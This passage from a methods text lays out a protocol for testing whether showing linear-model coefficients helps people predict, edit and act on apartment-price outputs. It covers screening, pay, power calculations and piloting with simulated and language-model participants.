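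The first 12 test apartments are all ordinary, and the last eight alternate between ordinary and unusual. The unusual ones come late, as in the apartment experiments, because an absurd output could make participants distrust the model even though they never see the test prices. The ordinary apartments among the last eight show whether answers changed because people were tired or had lost trust in the model. The fourth apartment experiment similarly placed an ordinary apartment between its two unusual ones.

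The screen shows the model's exact outputs. If they were rounded, as in the apartment experiments, a correct calculation would be scored as slightly wrong. Everyone has an on-screen calculator because the study is about using coefficients, not mental arithmetic. To measure how much arithmetic matters, the experimenter could withhold the calculator from a random half of each group.

### Coefficients visible or hidden at test

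In the main version, the coefficients stay on screen during the test, because people who use a published model can usually look them up. The test therefore measures whether people can use coefficients as a reference. A high score on the prediction task may mean only that they can follow a formula, which is acceptable because the study tests whether this ability carries over to the other tasks.

Hiding the coefficients during the test measures what people have learned and remember. This suits settings where people have to apply a rule without a screen, such as field work. It is also safer for surrogate models, because their weights for a case can reveal the answer. Mixing test cases in with training cases, as in the hotel-review study, makes forgetting less of a problem.

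The version with hidden coefficients needs its own participants, so that nobody can refresh their memory of the coefficients between test questions. People could do this in the wine and mushroom study. Researchers should also use the same version for every task they compare. If the coefficients are visible for predictions and hidden for decisions, a difference between the tasks could be due to memory.

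### Comprehension checks and pay

Experimenters often exclude people who fail questions about the instructions. Nofshin and colleagues recruited 287 people, and 156 passed. The results then come from people who follow such instructions easily, and may overstate how well coefficients would work for everyone else.

Exclusions can also create a false effect if the screening questions differ between groups. Suppose that half the recruits are good with numbers and have an average error of $50,000, the other half have an average error of $150,000, and seeing coefficients doesn't change anyone's error. The group that sees coefficients and the group that doesn't should then both average $100,000. If a quiz about coefficients removes four fifths of the weaker recruits from the coefficient group only, the people left in that group average about $67,000, and the coefficients appear to have reduced the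 error by a third.

Before being assigned to groups, everyone answers the same screening questions about reading a table and using the calculator. After assignment, participants answer questions about their own display and repeat any they get wrong until they get them right. The analysis includes everyone who was assigned, and the report gives the number of people who failed the screening.

Part of the pay depends on accuracy, so participants have a reason to study the display. For each apartment, they earn 20 cents minus 2 cents for every $50,000 of error, with a minimum of zero. They learn their bonus only at the end, because earlier feedback would reveal the answers. The apartment experiments paid a flat fee, so some participants may have made little effort.

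Bonuses should also be comparable across tasks. Arora and colleagues paid 10 cents for a correct guess but 20 cents for flipping the model's answer, which may have encouraged people to work harder at editing. Nofshin and colleagues paid a bonus to the best performer in each condition. This can encourage risky answers, because being slightly above average earns nothing extra.

### Preregistration and analysis

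Before collecting data, the researchers publish their main comparisons, their exclusion rules and the smallest gain they would consider worthwhile. Without that minimum gain, they might report "no improvement" whenever a result isn't significant, even if the study was too small to detect a useful gain. They should conclude that coefficients bring no worthwhile improvement only if the confidence interval excludes gains of that size.

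For each task, they then fit a mixed-effects model to the individual answers:

error = overall average + effect of coefficients + person's tendency + apartment's difficulty + remaining error

Some people are less accurate than others on every apartment, and some apartments are hard for everyone. The statistical model estimates both kinds of variation, so 20 answers from one person don't count as answers from 20 people. The effect of coefficients can also vary between apartments, and the researchers estimate it separately for ordinary and unusual ones.

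### Putting the tasks on one scale

A $50,000 reduction in simulation error is not equivalent to a $50,000 reduction in decision error, because people can eliminate simulation error completely but can't predict the random part of a sale price. The protocol therefore expresses each result as a share of the possible gain:

share = (error without coefficients − error with coefficients) / (error without coefficients − ideal user's error)

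The errors without coefficients come from the output-only group. Here is an example with invented results:

| Task | Error without coefficients | Error with coefficients | Ideal user's error | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | $160,000 | $40,000 | $0 | 75% |
| Editing | $200,000 | $110,000 | $0 | 45% |
| Decision | $150,000 | $140,000 | $100,000 | 20% |

Coefficients improve prediction 12 times as much as decisions when the improvement is measured in dollars, but less than four times as much when it is measured as a share of the possible gain. The share is negative if coefficients make people perform worse.

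The ideal user's performance is the upper limit for decisions, but she can reach it without the coefficients. A share of 20% therefore means that the coefficients closed a fifth of the gap between ordinary people's performance and the best possible performance, not that people used a fifth of the information in the coefficients.

The scale becomes unreliable when there is little room for improvement. If people without coefficients are only $2,000 worse than an ideal user, a chance difference of $1,000 changes the share by 50 percentage points. The confidence interval should reflect this uncertainty. One way to calculate it is to resample the participants many times and recompute the whole fraction each time.

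To claim that coefficients help more with one task than another, researchers have to test the difference between the shares. If the margins of error are 15 points for prediction and 30 for decisions, the difference of 55 points has a margin of √(15² + 30²) ≈ 34 points, so it is probably between 21 and 89 points.

### How many people the study needs

A study has 80% power for an effect of a given size if it would get a significant result four times out of five when the effect is real. For yes-or-no guesses, the smallest difference it can detect with this power is about:

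2.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / guesses per group)

Here p is the share of correct guesses, and 2.8 is the multiplier for the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. The hotel-review study had 25 people per group making 30 guesses each, or 750 guesses per group. If about half are correct, the smallest detectable difference is 2.8 × √(0.5 / 750) ≈ 0.072, or about 7 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,570 guesses per group, or 53 people making 30 guesses each.

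This assumes that each guess is independent, but some people are better at guessing than others. Statisticians measure this with the correlation r between two guesses by the same person. If each person makes k guesses, the required number of people increases by a factor of:

1 + (k − 1) × r

With 30 guesses and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 2.45. Detecting 5 points then takes 129 people per group instead of 53, and a study with 25 per group can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Even with unlimited questions, the study would need about 79 people per group, because a small sample might happen to contain unusually good or bad guessers.

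Asking for a number instead of a yes-or-no answer lets a study use fewer people, because each guess can be scored by how far off it is. Suppose people's guesses follow a bell curve centered on the model's actual output, with a standard deviation of $200,000 without coefficients and $160,000 with them. If a guess counts as correct when it is within $100,000, coefficients raise the success rate from 38% to 47%, and detecting this takes about 525 guesses per group. If the score is the distance in dollars, coefficients reduce the average error from $160,000 to $128,000, and detecting this takes about 184 guesses per group. With 20 independent guesses per person, that is 10 people per group instead of 27. The dollar score needs fewer guesses because it separates a $110,000 error from a $500,000 error, while the other score counts both as wrong.

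The decision task needs far more people because coefficients are likely to have a smaller effect. The published test statistics from the first apartment experiment allow rough estimates:

| Comparison | Standard deviation between people | Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation error | $117,000 | $75,000 | 39 |
| Decision error | $80,000 | $20,000 | 251 |
| Decision error | $80,000 | $10,000 | 1,005 |

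These differences are roughly as large as the ones found in that experiment. In the invented results above, the decision task improves by $10,000, so the study would need about a thousand people in each of the two decision groups. Using the same group size for both tasks would either waste money on the prediction task or leave the decision groups too small to give interpretable results. Estimates from a pilot with the actual apartments should replace these before the main study.

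### What each pattern of results would mean

In this table, "better" means that coefficients reliably improved performance. "Not better" means that the confidence interval excludes any worthwhile gain.

| Prediction | Decision | What researchers can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Coefficients help with both tasks. | Whether better understanding of the model caused the better decisions |
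| Better | Not better | People can use the coefficients to predict the output, but this doesn't improve their decisions here. | Whether they failed to notice the model's flaw or noticed it and failed to correct for it |
| Not better | Better | Coefficients help decisions even though people can't predict the output any better. A prediction task would have wrongly ruled out this display. | Which part of the display helped |
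| Not better | Not better | This display doesn't help these people with either task. | Whether another format or more training would help |

The scores for ordinary and unusual apartments help explain the second pattern. If people with coefficients do better on unusual apartments but worse on ordinary ones, they may be correcting the model too often. If they do worse on the unusual ones, the coefficients may be distracting them or leading them to believe the output is right, as may have happened in the apartment experiments.

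Because different people do each task, the study can't show whether those who predict well also decide well, even if performance improves on both tasks. Giving both tasks to the same people could show this, but the first task might influence the second, and a correlation between them might only reflect that some people are better with numbers. If an interval includes both zero and a worthwhile gain, the result fits none of the four patterns and the researchers need more data.

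### Piloting with simulated participants

Researchers can test a design before paying participants by running a program that stands in for one. The simplest such program is given the price rule and makes the best possible use of the display. If it can't do better than the model's output on the test apartments, then coefficients can't help participants improve on that output either. The program shows how well participants could do but doesn't predict how they will behave.

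Nofshin and colleagues built simulated users with human limits. Each is a decision tree, at most two questions deep, that learns from ten examples and rounds its inputs to one significant figure. To simulate limited attention, one version uses only the two largest weights when predicting an output. The researchers compared feature weights with different properties on three tasks: predicting the output, predicting whether it would rise or fall after a change, and detecting whether a forbidden feature had influenced it.

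The simulations produced 17 differences between kinds of explanation. Seven of these also appeared among the 156 real participants, and none went significantly in the opposite direction. Among the better-performing half of participants, 13 of the 17 appeared. That is encouraging, but each condition had only about ten people, so about five in its better half. The study could easily have missed real differences, and significance tests on so few people, chosen for their high scores, are not very reliable.

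The researchers also chose test cases in a way that made agreement between the simulation and real people more likely. They preferred cases that the simulated user got right with the explanation it did best with and wrong with the others, though they included some that didn't fit this pattern. They also tested people in only four of the 18 simulated conditions, chosen because the simulation had found differences there. The study therefore can't show how often a simulation would miss a display that helps real people, which is the most serious mistake a pilot can make.

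In the prediction task with time pressure, participants fell into two clusters, one with nearly perfect scores and one close to guessing, which a single kind of simulated user won't reproduce. In the forbidden-feature task, people did better than the simulation because they checked whether a weight was exactly zero, while the simulation's decision tree had learned a cut-off that was too high. CoXAM, the model of human reasoning in *Rules or Weights?*, is designed to represent such strategies directly, and it matched people's answers better than standard machine-learning models used to simulate people did.

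Researchers have also used language models as participants. *ConSim* (2025) has them predict another model's outputs from explanations, which makes much larger experiments affordable. The paper presents this as an approximation that can justify later studies with people, not replace them. Nofshin and colleagues warn that language models may remember and apply complex explanations in ways that people can't. On the apartment prediction task, a language model that easily multiplies and adds would make coefficients look more usable than they are for people.

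A language model doesn't need to match people's scores to be useful in a pilot, as long as it puts the displays in the right order. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give a condition that guarantees this. If ε is the gap between the language model's average score and people's average score μ for a display, the order of displays i and j is safe when:

|ε_i − ε_j| < |μ_i − μ_j|

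In one human study, people learned to judge blood alcohol levels. They were right 63.6% of the time after counterfactual explanations and 61.4% after causal ones. A language model that scored 5 points higher than people on both would still rank the two explanations correctly. If it scored 2 points higher on counterfactual explanations and 5 points higher on causal ones, its scores would be 65.6% and 66.4%, and the ranking would be reversed.

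By this condition, simulations are more trustworthy for the prediction task than for the decision task. In the apartment experiment, the two coefficients affected simulation error so much that a simulation could be quite inaccurate and still get the order right. The differences in decision error were so small that a slight bias toward one display could reverse them.

Kenny and colleagues tested 14 language models on adaptations of five human studies. In one, healthcare professionals had used three kinds of explanation to improve a model's training data. Twelve of the 14 language models produced rankings of the explanations that correlated positively with the human ranking, but the confidence interval was entirely above zero for only five. Three kinds of explanation can be ranked in only six orders, half of which correlate positively with the human ranking, so a positive correlation is weak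 evidence for any single model. The intervals also treat the human ranking as certain, although it came from a sample of 70 people.

False positives are a more serious problem. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses a comparison of language models with 156 published experiments. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If one model had both rates, a significant simulated result would be almost no evidence of whether people would show the effect. This matters here because coefficients often made no detectable difference to people's decisions.

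Language models also tend to exaggerate the size of effects, so researchers shouldn't use them to decide how many people to recruit. If a simulated effect is twice the real one, the study will have only a quarter of the people it needs. A model's training data may also include descriptions of the experiment it is simulating, which is why Kenny and colleagues replaced the blood-alcohol formula with invented data. The apartment experiments are public too, so a simulated pilot should use different features and coefficients.

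For this protocol, simulated participants are best for finding confusing instructions, scoring errors and apartments where the displays can't make a difference. Researchers shouldn't use the simulated results to decide whether to drop the decision task or whether coefficients work.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues favor statistical calibration when researchers want to include simulated answers in their final estimate. In a simple version, the researchers simulate many participants and also collect answers from a smaller group of real people on the same questions. Suppose coefficients reduce decision error by $30,000 in the large simulation, but on the shared questions the simulated reduction is $22,000 larger than the real one. The corrected estimate is $30,000 − $22,000 = $8,000. The real answers correct the bias, and the simulated answers can make the estimate more precise if they vary in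 the same way as the real ones. If they don't, the researchers still have to recruit nearly as many people as they would without the simulation.
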